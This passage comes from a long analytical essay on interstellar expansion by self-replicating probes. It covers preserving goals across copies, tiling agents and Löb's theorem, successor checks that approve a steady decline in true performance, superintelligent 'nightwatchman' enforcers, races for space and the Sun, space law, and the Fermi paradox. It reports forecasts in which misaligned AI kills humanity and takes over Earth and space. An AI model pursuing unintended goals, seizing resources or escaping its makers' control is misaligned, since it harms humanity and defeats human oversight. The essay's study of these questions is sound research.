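P(error) = 3p² × (1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.01, that is about 0.0003, and more copies reduce it very quickly. The last column below assumes a goal that takes a billion bits to write down.

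| Copies | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per century | Expected wrong votes in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 billion |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 3.4 billion |
| 21 | 3 × 10^-17 | 0.3 |
| 31 | 2.6 × 10^-24 | 0.00000003 |

All 31 copies would weigh less than a ten-billionth of a gram if stored at the density of DNA, which Armstrong and Sandberg used to estimate how much data a probe could carry. Every probe could carry all of them and hold the vote on board, so distance wouldn't matter.

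The repairs have to be regular, though. If the machine skipped them for 10,000 years, each copy of a bit would have about a 43 per cent chance of being wrong, and a vote among 31 copies would get more than a fifth of the bits wrong. So a probe crossing between galaxies couldn't stay dormant the whole way. Voting also assumes that errors are independent, but a bug in the program that counts the votes could damage every copy at once. And voting doesn't protect against someone who can deliberately rewrite most of the copies.

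Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century lock in* describes the same technique as a way to reverse any change, whatever its cause. He thinks it could keep a largely digital society stable for billions of years, though he counts lock-in among the weak points of his argument about the importance of this century.

### The same words in new places

Storing a goal faithfully doesn't determine how to apply it. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and judges still disagree about what the phrase covers. Copies of a machine at a thousand stars would each face different hard cases, and each copy's early decisions would guide its later ones. The copies could end up pursuing different goals in practice, even if every stored bit stayed the same. Tegmark also doubts that a machine would keep its goal as it learned more, and that doubt applies to each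 copy separately.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest a good solution, which is to preserve the original mind as well as its instructions. The machine could wake a stored copy in its original state, explain the new case and ask for a decision. Each probe could carry a copy, and all the copies would give the same answer to the same question. But two colonies that had already diverged might explain the same case differently. If the case involved a million years of new science, the stored mind would have to learn a great deal before it could answer, and might change in the process.

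A machine's goal may also not be stored separately from its knowledge. In the neural networks behind current AI systems, the same trained numbers shape both what a system knows and what it tries to do, so training that adds knowledge can also change its aims. Freezing the network, so that these numbers stay fixed, preserves both, but a frozen network can't learn much about its new surroundings. The machine could let some copies learn, have frozen copies check their decisions, and reset any learning copies that strayed from the goal. This would work as long as the frozen copies could follow the learning copies' reasoning.

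Once copies differ, selection favours those that spread faster. Suppose one copy in a million starts putting all its resources into new probes and so multiplies 1 per cent faster in each generation. Its descendants would be as numerous as the rest after about 1,400 generations. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled this kind of selection at an expanding frontier.

How much this matters depends on how often the machine copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reaches nearly every star in range within two or three generations, too few for a 1 per cent advantage to make any difference. Crossing the galaxy in hops of ten light years would take about 10,000 generations. If each copying had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a lasting change, the chance that a lineage had changed would be 0.06 per cent after three generations and 86 per cent after 10,000. An agent that wanted to keep its goal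 would therefore have reason to launch as many probes as it could from home.

### Trusting a more capable successor

A machine might also redesign itself or its successors on purpose. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that Bostrom's argument that an agent will keep its goal holds if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges those effects by its present goal. A paperclip maker that judged them by its new goal could adopt the goal of doing nothing and count that as complete success.

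An agent may want its successor to share its goal, but knowing that it will is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents", meaning agents that approve of successors like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a system of mathematical logic called T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same policy, but it can't check the successor's actions one by one because it can't predict them all. It therefore needs the general principle that any action T proves safe really is safe.

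Löb's theorem is the obstacle. Write □X for "T proves X" and S for "this action is safe", so that the principle becomes □S → S. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → S. The argument then runs:

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S, since the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, which is □L. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of S. So □L → □S.
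3. Adding the principle □S → S gives □L → S.
4. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and therefore □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together prove S.

T has proved the action safe without using any facts about it. The same steps would work for any action, including a disastrous one, so an agent that adopted the principle for every action could prove anything.

The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but that successor could only trust one with a still weaker logic, so a chain that starts ten levels up ends after ten copies. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which would be little use on a probe a thousand light years away. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which every agent in an endless chain can act independently and justify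 the next, without their logic falling below a set strength. In one, an odd side effect is that the agents believe standard set theory contains a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in that logic, but an agent using it would still need evidence about its particular successor.

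Probabilistic reasoning may offer a simpler way to avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest, an agent chooses a complete policy for every situation it might meet, and results are assumed to depend only on what the agent does, not how it thinks. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

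Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance and no later decision-maker has to earn trust. Their theorem for an agent that decides case by case relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their model also treats every self-modification as certain to work. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description, that such results were still a long way from giving practical advice that wasn't obvious. A small group was still meeting regularly in January 2026, according to *Understanding trust project update* (2026). A month later, in *Coherent care*, Demski was finding it hard to settle on an achievable next step.

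### Testing instead of proving

An agent could test its successors and launch those that passed. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the check on itself, then fails if the check approves it and succeeds if the check rejects it. Adding randomness or hiding the check doesn't restore the guarantee.

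A check with a time limit avoids this trap, because a candidate that runs the whole check inside itself takes too long to pass. But such a check can approve a steady decline. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs that each do better than the last on a timed test and worse overall. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Update | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly to count | Failed | Test score | True score |
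|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No program in the series is trying to deceive anyone. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. This is sensible for machines that stay on Earth, but a probe's most important behaviour might appear only after a million years of flight, when its makers could no longer call it back.

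These results are much less of a problem for an agent that is willing to stop improving. It could test one design for as long as it liked, then send it everywhere with orders to reject every change, which would keep any bad change from being approved. It would give up any later improvement and might lose to a rival that kept improving, so how well a goal survives may depend on how much competition the agent faces.

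### Goals that refer to "me" or "here"

Perfect copying can turn copies into rivals. If a machine's goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, it and its copy work toward the same outcome. But if the goal is "as many paperclips as possible for me", "me" refers to a different machine in each copy. Error correction would find nothing to repair, because the goal is stored identically in both machines.

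Suppose copies A and B arrive at the same asteroid belt. Each can share the metal or try to seize it, but fighting wastes some of it.

| | Paperclips for A | Paperclips for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A seizes, B shares | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B seizes, A shares | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Both seize | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Copies that count the total number of paperclips always prefer sharing. If each counts only its own, A gets more by seizing than by sharing, 80 rather than 50 if B shares and 30 rather than nothing if B seizes. The same is true of B, so both seize, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had shared.

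A and B might still share because they are copies. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory tech report* discusses "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. If A and B both believe that they will choose alike, each is choosing between 50 and 30, so both share. That belief is plausible for two copies that have just parted and face the same situation. After a million years of different experience, A would have much less reason to think that B's choice would match its own.

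A selfish machine that foresaw this rivalry would be reluctant to launch exact copies of itself, since it would be using resources to create competitors. A designer could avoid the rivalry by replacing "me" in the goal with a name, such as "the machine built on Earth with serial number 1". Every copy would then work for that machine. Words like "here" and "this planet" also need to be replaced with names. If a machine with the goal of protecting "this planet" were copied to Andromeda, the copy would protect a planet there and have no reason to care about Earth.

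### Ruling at a distance

Some writers conclude from the delays that no government could rule distant settlements. *Far coordination* accepts that a civilisation on one planet or several could police its members, but argues that one spread between stars couldn't without some way to coordinate over vast distances. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) notes that the Outer Space Treaty limits states' territorial expansion into space but requires them to oversee non-governmental organisations there. If a company broke the rules at a star 50 light years away, its government would find out after 50 years, and an order to stop would arrive a century after the offence.

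Agreements between equals have the same weakness. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who each promise to use some resources for something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out.

A government might send only machines that mine and ship material home, and forbid them to found settlements. But a machine that could mine a whole planetary system and copy itself could probably run a settlement too, so the government would still be relying on it to obey a fixed rule.

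Forethought proposes making such a rule the basis of government. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the minimal state that only protects people and property. It would enforce a short code against seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or risking the destruction of the universe. It would keep enough power to overrule everyone else in its star system, so it could enforce the code without outside help. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman.

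The argument from delay is therefore convincing for governments that watch, decide and punish from a centre, but much weaker for machines that carry the rule with them and are built to obey it. Delay would still make the rule slow to change. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could accept updates after a vote. If officials counted the votes at the centre of the Milky Way, ballots from the edge would take 50,000 years to arrive and the result another 50,000 to get back. Meanwhile, different regions would enforce different versions of the rule, and anyone who could forge an update could take over whole star systems.

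Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If every system uses the same design, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they all fail. With 100 designs, each guarding a hundredth of the systems, the chance that at least one design fails rises to about 9.5 per cent, but each failure affects only that share. Using many designs is better if the damage stays local, but worse if a single rogue system could destroy everything.

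Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Such guarantees look easier to get for a fixed machine with a short list of duties than for one that keeps redesigning itself. But the nightwatchman has to stay more powerful than every other AI in its system, so if those improve, it may have to improve too. That brings back the problem of trusting a successor. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until technology is close to its limits. A nightwatchman launched then would have few upgrades left to make, and by Ord's figures the wait need not put many galaxies out of reach.

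## Models and forecasts of competition for space

Forethought's scheme works only if somebody can stop probes that have no nightwatchman from leaving. If nobody can, settlers with different aims may compete for the same stars. An agent that would have been content to wait a million years might then have to leave at once to get anything.

### Why a frontier rewards haste

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how settlers would behave if nobody could enforce a claim to an empty star. In his model, a "seed" lands at a star and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Whichever seed reaches a star first keeps it. While there are still plenty of empty stars, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

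G = N / A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number that have to set out for one to survive the flight.

If G is above 1, the settlers multiply, and they can leave each star sooner to spread faster, though they then multiply less. Suppose the stars are ten light years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, one seed in ten survives, and a colony's resources grow by 8 per cent a year.

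| | Patient settlers | Hasty settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent at each star | 100 | 40 |
| Seeds launched | 1,000 | 10 |
| Seeds that survive | 100 | 1 |
| Years per hop, including the flight | 120 | 60 |
| Distance covered in 12,000 years | 1,000 light years | 2,000 light years |

The hasty settlers barely replace themselves, but they reach new stars first. Some of their descendants fall a little behind the front, multiply there and take most of the remaining stars before the patient settlers arrive. Any group at the front that more than replaces itself could go faster still. Hanson concludes that the front ends up moving at the highest speed colonies can sustain, with an average of only one seed from each colony surviving to found another.

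The same pressure affects how many resources settlers put into each seed. If the dangers are spread evenly along the route, halving the risk per light year reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. If a colony would have to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, it would need only a million seeds that faced half the risk. It would therefore be worth putting up to a million times as many resources into each one.

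A single owner of the whole region would have little reason to hurry like this. By Ord's figures, a thousand-year delay would put only about one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies out of range, and the owner could use what it saved for something it wanted.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers would strip whatever supported fast growth and ignore material that took too long to yield a return. Those who fell behind would try to catch up with the front instead of building anything lasting. However, Hanson finds that settlers with the preferences that selection favours should stay home until growth there begins to slow, because until then they gain more by investing at home.

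These results depend on settlers having varied aims, acting independently and spreading for long enough that selection determines who is at the front. *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier* (Hanson, 2008) treats coordination as the central issue. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they mostly compete, which is why biologists can use selection to predict their behaviour. Humanity's descendants might behave differently if they coordinated on larger scales.

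Selection for speed also allows settlers to care about other things. Suppose one civilisation only wants to spread and another wants to create happy lives. The second could use the same probes with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once there was nowhere left to settle. If the extra data slowed its probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. That difference would eventually decide the race in an endless universe, but the reachable universe is finite. The second civilisation would still have to use up a lot of resources along the way, and its probes would have to keep their goal until the race was over.

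### A race with only a few jumps

Hanson's settlers make many short hops. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) instead considers competitors who launch directly at distant targets, as in his earlier work with Armstrong. He assumes mature technology that can turn any matter into energy without loss.

Suppose a group has a mass R of matter. It turns a share f into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The energy released has to equal the probes' kinetic energy:

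(1 − f) × R × c² = (γ − 1) × f × R × c²

This gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

v = c × √(1 − f²)

If a group turns 60 per cent of its matter into probes and burns the other 40 per cent, the probes travel at √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times the speed of light. Each probe then uses up part of its mass to stop. The last column below uses Sandberg's formula for a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light.

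| Share of matter turned into probes | Speed (share of light speed) | Share of the original matter that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 56% |
| 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 30% | 95% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Raising a probe's speed from 80 to 99.5 per cent of light speed shortens the journey by about a fifth but reduces the cargo by a factor of 40. This would rarely be worthwhile for a settler with no rivals, because the galaxy would still be empty when a slower probe arrived, but a settler with a rival might lose the galaxy by choosing the slower speed.

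Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as its rival and uses its extra matter to make them faster. If the poorer group launches at 80 per cent of light speed and the richer one has 20 per cent more matter, the richer group can reach 87 per cent. Its probes will arrive about 95,000 years earlier at a target a million light years away, and they will reach every other target first too.

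The poorer group could aim fewer, faster probes at the best targets, but if the richer group saw this, it could do the same, though it would then reach some other places later. Secrecy would help the poorer group. So would any upper limit on speed, such as one set by dust damage, because extra resources would no longer make probes faster once both groups reached it. The groups might then launch huge numbers of unreliable probes, each with a small chance of success. Sandberg identifies this as one of the few cases in which it would make sense to use a large share of all resources on launches.

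Leaving first isn't always an advantage. A later launch at a higher speed v₂ overtakes an earlier one at v₁ if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance and d is the delay. A probe to the Andromeda galaxy at 81 per cent of light speed would arrive about 38,000 years before one that left at the same time at 80 per cent. It would be worth waiting any shorter period for that one-point improvement. To a star ten light years away, the same improvement would save only 56 days. Competitors who want distant galaxies therefore have a selfish reason to keep improving their technology, while those who want nearby stars have a reason to hurry.

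Competitors can also gather resources nearby before launching toward a distant target. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away, which takes 240 years. The other group's probes would take 361 years if sent directly, but if the group first spreads to nearby stars and pools what it finds, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources.

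This example ignores the time needed to put new resources to use, which Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier estimated at about 40 years. A group delayed that long would lose the 200-light-year race, though the delay would hardly matter in a race to another galaxy. The richer group could also prevent the manoeuvre by claiming the nearby stars itself.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claim once someone has settled it. A defender able to convert matter into energy could destroy the resources before an invader took them, so the invader would lose whatever it had spent on the attack. This threat is a good deterrent against an attacker who wants the resources, but it wouldn't stop one who wanted to eliminate a rival or end something happening there. It also requires an established defender, because a newly landed probe couldn't destroy a planetary system's resources to keep them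 from someone who arrived a month later.

Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions about waste mainly because they assume different numbers of generations of settlement. Selection has more time to favour settlers who devote more resources to moving on if expansion takes thousands of short hops rather than two or three long jumps. Long jumps also needn't use much matter. By Sandberg's method, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of light speed. (The paper gives a tenth of that mass per star for the reachable universe, but its figures for smaller regions imply the higher number.) Long jumps therefore make heavy waste much less likely, if probes can survive the trip. They also give anyone who loses the first race less chance to recover.

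### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

If the richer side wins the race to the galaxies, the most important contest may happen before anyone leaves the solar system. A model discussed by people who work on space governance divides the competition into three stages. First, someone could gain control of Earth's resources, probably with AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody did, someone could gain control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody did that either, the competition would move to the rest of the galaxy, where distance makes control by one side much harder. As a rough guess, the model assigns Earth about 70 per cent of the influence over the long-term outcome, the Sun nearly all the rest and the galaxy almost none.

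The second stage offers an enormous amount of energy. The Sun's output is about 2 billion times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even a thousandth of that output would be about 20 billion times the power that people use now, or 6 billion times after the two-thirds loss that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for.

A small head start could be decisive because the swarm's collectors would power the construction of more collectors. If two builders grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant until the leader runs out of room, and its size depends on how fast they double:

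| Doubling time | Advantage from starting one year earlier |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

If a swarm grows 670-fold every five years, as in the rough Mercury calculation, a builder with a one-year lead would have a swarm about 3.7 times as large as its rival's. In the model, the leader could use its extra power for lasers or missiles to stop the other builder. It could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's, which might start a race towards the closest orbit that the equipment could survive.

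Critics have objected that growth on Earth might decide the competition before it reaches space. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, so power use could double about 13 times before exceeding that supply. If two countries start at the same size and one completes all 13 doublings while the other grows at four-fifths of its rate, the slower country will have completed only about ten and will be a sixth of the leader's size. That advantage could be enough to decide who gets into space. If two rivals grew at nearly the same rate, however, both could reach Earth's limits without either gaining control, and access to the rest of the Sun's energy would then matter a great deal.

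Another objection is that rivals wouldn't wait. Anyone able to build a self-replicating industry in space could probably build one on Earth too, and every country with the technology would expand as fast as it could. A year's lead might then never arise, because giving a competitor a year would be like forgoing a century of ordinary growth. Defenders of the model reply that a weaker country could devote all its resources to space while stronger ones concentrated on Earth. An asteroid-mining company could also start with equipment already in place, and might hide its intentions for a while by keeping its thin collectors edge-on to Earth or working on the far side of the Sun.

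The reply about concealment is weak. Nobody has the machines for such a project, and the effort to develop them would probably be larger than the Apollo programme and so very hard to hide. The objection about rivals is convincing for the start of the race, but it doesn't require rivals to grow equally fast afterwards. With a doubling time of one month, even a week's lead gives an advantage of about 17 per cent, and by Sandberg's reasoning a fairly small advantage could decide who reached every distant target first.

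Control of the Sun would also help against anyone who tried to leave for another star without first building a swarm. Such a group might need lasers in the solar system to push its craft, and a rival with a swarm could interfere with the lasers. Once several groups had swarms around different stars, attacking would become harder. An attacker 100 light years away would see the defences as they were a century earlier, and after the attack arrived, would wait another century to learn whether it had worked. The defender could spend that time rebuilding.

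### What forecasts say about space

Most forecasts that mention space treat expansion as a consequence of fast progress in AI. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has two endings. In one, AI systems that don't share human goals kill nearly everyone in 2030, and by 2035 their robots have turned trillions of tonnes of material into satellites around the Sun. In the other, people settle the solar system with help from AI. A trillion tonnes would be a tiny part of a Dyson swarm, but if it were spread as thinly as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would catch about 13 times as much sunlight as Earth does.

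The group has since moved its AI forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all consider 2027 the likely year for a "superhuman AI researcher", unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold increase in pace. Several simple projections from recent trends then give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

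This is evidence about when AI could take over research, which a self-replicating probe would require. Estimating when expansion could begin requires further assumptions about how quickly AI could run experiments, build factories and find a way to make every part from raw ore. If those steps also went quickly, competition for the Sun could begin within a decade or two. If one of them was slow, adding more AI researchers might help less than expected.

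MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of progress into a decade or less, and that the resulting technological and industrial growth could lead to races to grab resources beyond Earth. They list these races among several "grand challenges", along with new weapons and autocracies that rely on AI. They also argue that people can't always leave these problems to later AI systems. A fast enough race for space, for example, could end before anyone asked those systems for advice.

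Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast expansion that doesn't depend on competition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's main scenario, an AI with goals that nobody intended kills humanity, uses up Earth and sends probes to other stars. The forecast is based on the AI's motives, so it depends on the same disputed premises as Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Competition is a separate reason to expect expansion, because an AI or a government with modest aims might still claim the Sun's energy to keep a rival from having all of it.

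A country could try to win much earlier by shutting its rivals out of space. In a November 2026 podcast summarised in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They consider whether the country could then use interceptors in orbit to keep rivals out. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with ground-based lasers or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability but not use it. A large launch lead would also bring some advantages without any fighting, including the best orbits, more practice and factories that no longer depend on material from Earth.

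China might meanwhile be ahead on Earth. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether a lead in space could make up for that, the same question that divides supporters and critics of the three-stage model. The answer probably depends on whether industry in space could grow without constant supplies from Earth. As long as it needed them, the country with the bigger economy could keep catching up.

### What space law forbids and allows

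The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming territory in space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying a place. It also allows every country to explore and use space freely. It doesn't specify who owns material that someone has dug up.

The United States addressed this gap in 2015 with a law that lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that dozens of countries have signed, reflect a similar view, but some lawyers argue that taking resources amounts to appropriating the place they come from. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of humanity and required countries to set up an international system for sharing them, but no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it.

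Most of the steps towards a Dyson swarm have some precedent. Spacecraft collect sunlight without anyone objecting. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back pieces of asteroids, and other countries accepted that the samples belonged to the agencies that collected them. Dismantling all of Mercury would be harder to defend, because nothing would be left for other countries to use. A swarm that shaded everyone else's collectors might also break the Outer Space Treaty's requirement to consider other countries' interests.

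The treaty has few means of enforcement, and a country can withdraw with a year's notice. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, grabbing unowned resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority. A country with that advantage would have little to fear from a court. Law would be much more useful before the race, while the leading countries still needed each other's cooperation and companies still needed licences to launch. A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* therefore suggests that influencing SpaceX, which is well placed to dominate early settlements on the Moon and Mars, could achieve more than helping to write European rules on space resources.

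### Agreeing on shares

Hanson's wildfire scenario depends on nobody being able to own a star before reaching it. If settlers agreed on who owned what before they left, and could enforce the agreement, arriving early would gain them nothing and they could travel as slowly as they liked.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, includes a plan of this kind and, unlike "AI 2027", is a recommendation. The United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and in the epilogue everyone on Earth receives a share of the resources in space, which they could keep or sell. With 10 billion people and Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, an equal share would be two galaxies. A supplement to the scenario suggests enforcing property rights by putting a nightwatchman on every probe, an idea that Forethought later developed. Forethought adds rules against racing,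 so that owners wouldn't burn resources just to go faster.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that buying and selling would extend the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into space and make it permanent. Some people would own many galaxies while others remained in a permanent underclass, even if they were rich by 2026 standards. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that sales would produce this outcome, since there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That is plausible for the first few years, but if the rights last billions of years, people will have plenty of time to sell them on bad terms. Limiting how much anyone could sell, or letting shares expire, would address this more directly.

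The same commenter worries less about the buyers than about the owners, because equal shares would give large parts of the universe to fanatics. The scenario forbids slavery and torture, but acknowledges that an advanced AI might need a good deal of thought to decide exactly what those words cover. One reply compares equal shares to religious toleration, which has worked better than fighting over whose religion should rule, and adds that few groups would keep the same dogma for thousands of years. But an owner could ask an AI to keep a community faithful forever, and believers might compete to show their loyalty by doing so. That would weaken the comparison, since toleration has worked partly because people could change their minds or leave. A right to leave would help, but less so if the nearest place with different rules were in another galaxy.

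A more basic objection is that the shares might be worthless. *On owning galaxies* argues that it shows a lack of imagination to expect property rights to survive superintelligence and let people trade AI shares for galaxies. A commenter replies that property rights might survive if AI systems keep following the instructions of the companies that built them. If the AI systems didn't share human goals, nobody would get anything. Dividing up space in advance therefore can't replace control of the AI that would enforce the division, but it could still reduce the temptation to rush, as long as the participants expected the agreement to hold.

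Two powerful countries could make a simpler bargain about the solar system. Parrack and Davidson think that the possibility of dominance in space might shape an agreement between the United States and China even if no race began. The levelling agent described earlier would prefer half of the Sun's energy to an even chance of all or none. An agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between the two, except that sharing saves the resources both sides would use up in a race. A country that is confident of winning has less reason to share, so an agreement is easiest while neither side knows who is ahead. Each side would also need to verify that the other wasn't building in secret, which is one reason the thinness of solar collectors might matter.

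### Agreeing to wait

Forethought also recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which would let people learn more before committing to something permanent. By Ord's figures, even a million-year delay would put few galaxies out of reach.

Some people would delay space settlement much longer. An essay in Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of universal conflict is unconvincing, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Both positions are compatible with a short delay, because people could use the time to make settlement safer if it is dangerous and would lose almost nothing if it isn't.

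The hard part of delaying expansion would be keeping everyone in the solar system. Sandberg argues that the weaker side would have the most to gain from launching early in secret, because it would expect to lose a fair race. An authority strong enough to prevent such launches for a million years would have enormous power over everyone in the solar system, and might never give it up.

Competitors who only wanted distant galaxies would need less policing. Sandberg's condition for a worthwhile delay and Hanson's advice to wait for slower growth both give them reasons to stay until their technology stops improving. Competition for the Sun's energy is different because a builder with a fast doubling time falls further behind every week it waits. A treaty that postponed interstellar launches but let each country build unlimited solar collectors would not slow that competition, and the winner could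 later decide whether to keep the treaty.

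## What the empty sky shows about expansion

A treaty to delay expansion fails if one participant breaks it. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart applied much the same reasoning to the history of the Milky Way. If many technological species had arisen before humanity, just one that spread through the galaxy would have reached the Sun long ago. Nobody seems to be here, so Hart concluded that humanity is alone in the galaxy. In "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist" (1980), Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing settlers with self-replicating probes, which don't need habitable planets.

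The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If technological species were common, many would have arisen in the Milky Way long before humanity.
2. At least one of them would have launched self-replicating probes.
3. Such probes could spread through the galaxy in much less time than its age.
4. If they had come to the Solar System, people would have noticed.
5. Nobody has noticed any, so technological species aren't common.

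The timing is the best-supported part of the argument. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that even slow ships could settle the galaxy's disc in 50 million to a billion years, at most about a tenth of its age. They also cite an estimate that 75 per cent of the stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. If one in a billion of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars had produced an intelligent species, there would have been about 250 such species.

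Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that expansion would be slow and uneven, more like diffusion, and could leave large gaps. They also suggested that some civilisations might build probes to hunt other probes, or that visitors might have deliberately avoided the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, finds these replies unconvincing. Later simulations showed that hunters would generally do little to reduce the number of probes. Deliberate avoidance would require one policy across the whole galaxy, though a single early civilisation might enforce one. Gaps are more plausible for settlers who need a particular kind of planet than for machines that can use almost any rock.

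People might not have noticed probes in our Solar System. Ellery says the search for artefacts here is much neglected, and thinks that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which an old nuclear reactor might have left behind. Mercury is still intact, which is good evidence against machines that use up everything they reach, but much weaker evidence against a few dormant probes.

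### Probes from other galaxies

Hart's conclusion might seem easy to accept, since one galaxy could be empty by chance. But if probes can cross the space between galaxies, many more places could have sent them. Armstrong and Sandberg's reverse calculation counts the galaxies that could have sent probes here by now:

| Time since launch | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
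| 1 billion years | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

Suppose each galaxy had a one-in-a-million chance of launching such probes two billion years ago. If the probes travelled at half the speed of light, 2.57 million galaxies would be in range, and the chance that none of them launched any would be e^(−2.57), or about 8 per cent. An explanation of the silence therefore has to show either that expansion starts in fewer than about one galaxy per million, or why the probes wouldn't have reached us or changed anything here.

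### How few starts would fill the universe

Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended this reasoning to expansions that could start at any time. His model has three parameters:

- The spawn rate, λ, is the average number of expansions that start in each galaxy per billion years.
- The speed, u, is how fast each expansion spreads through the space around it.
- The start time is the earliest date after the Big Bang at which an expansion could begin.

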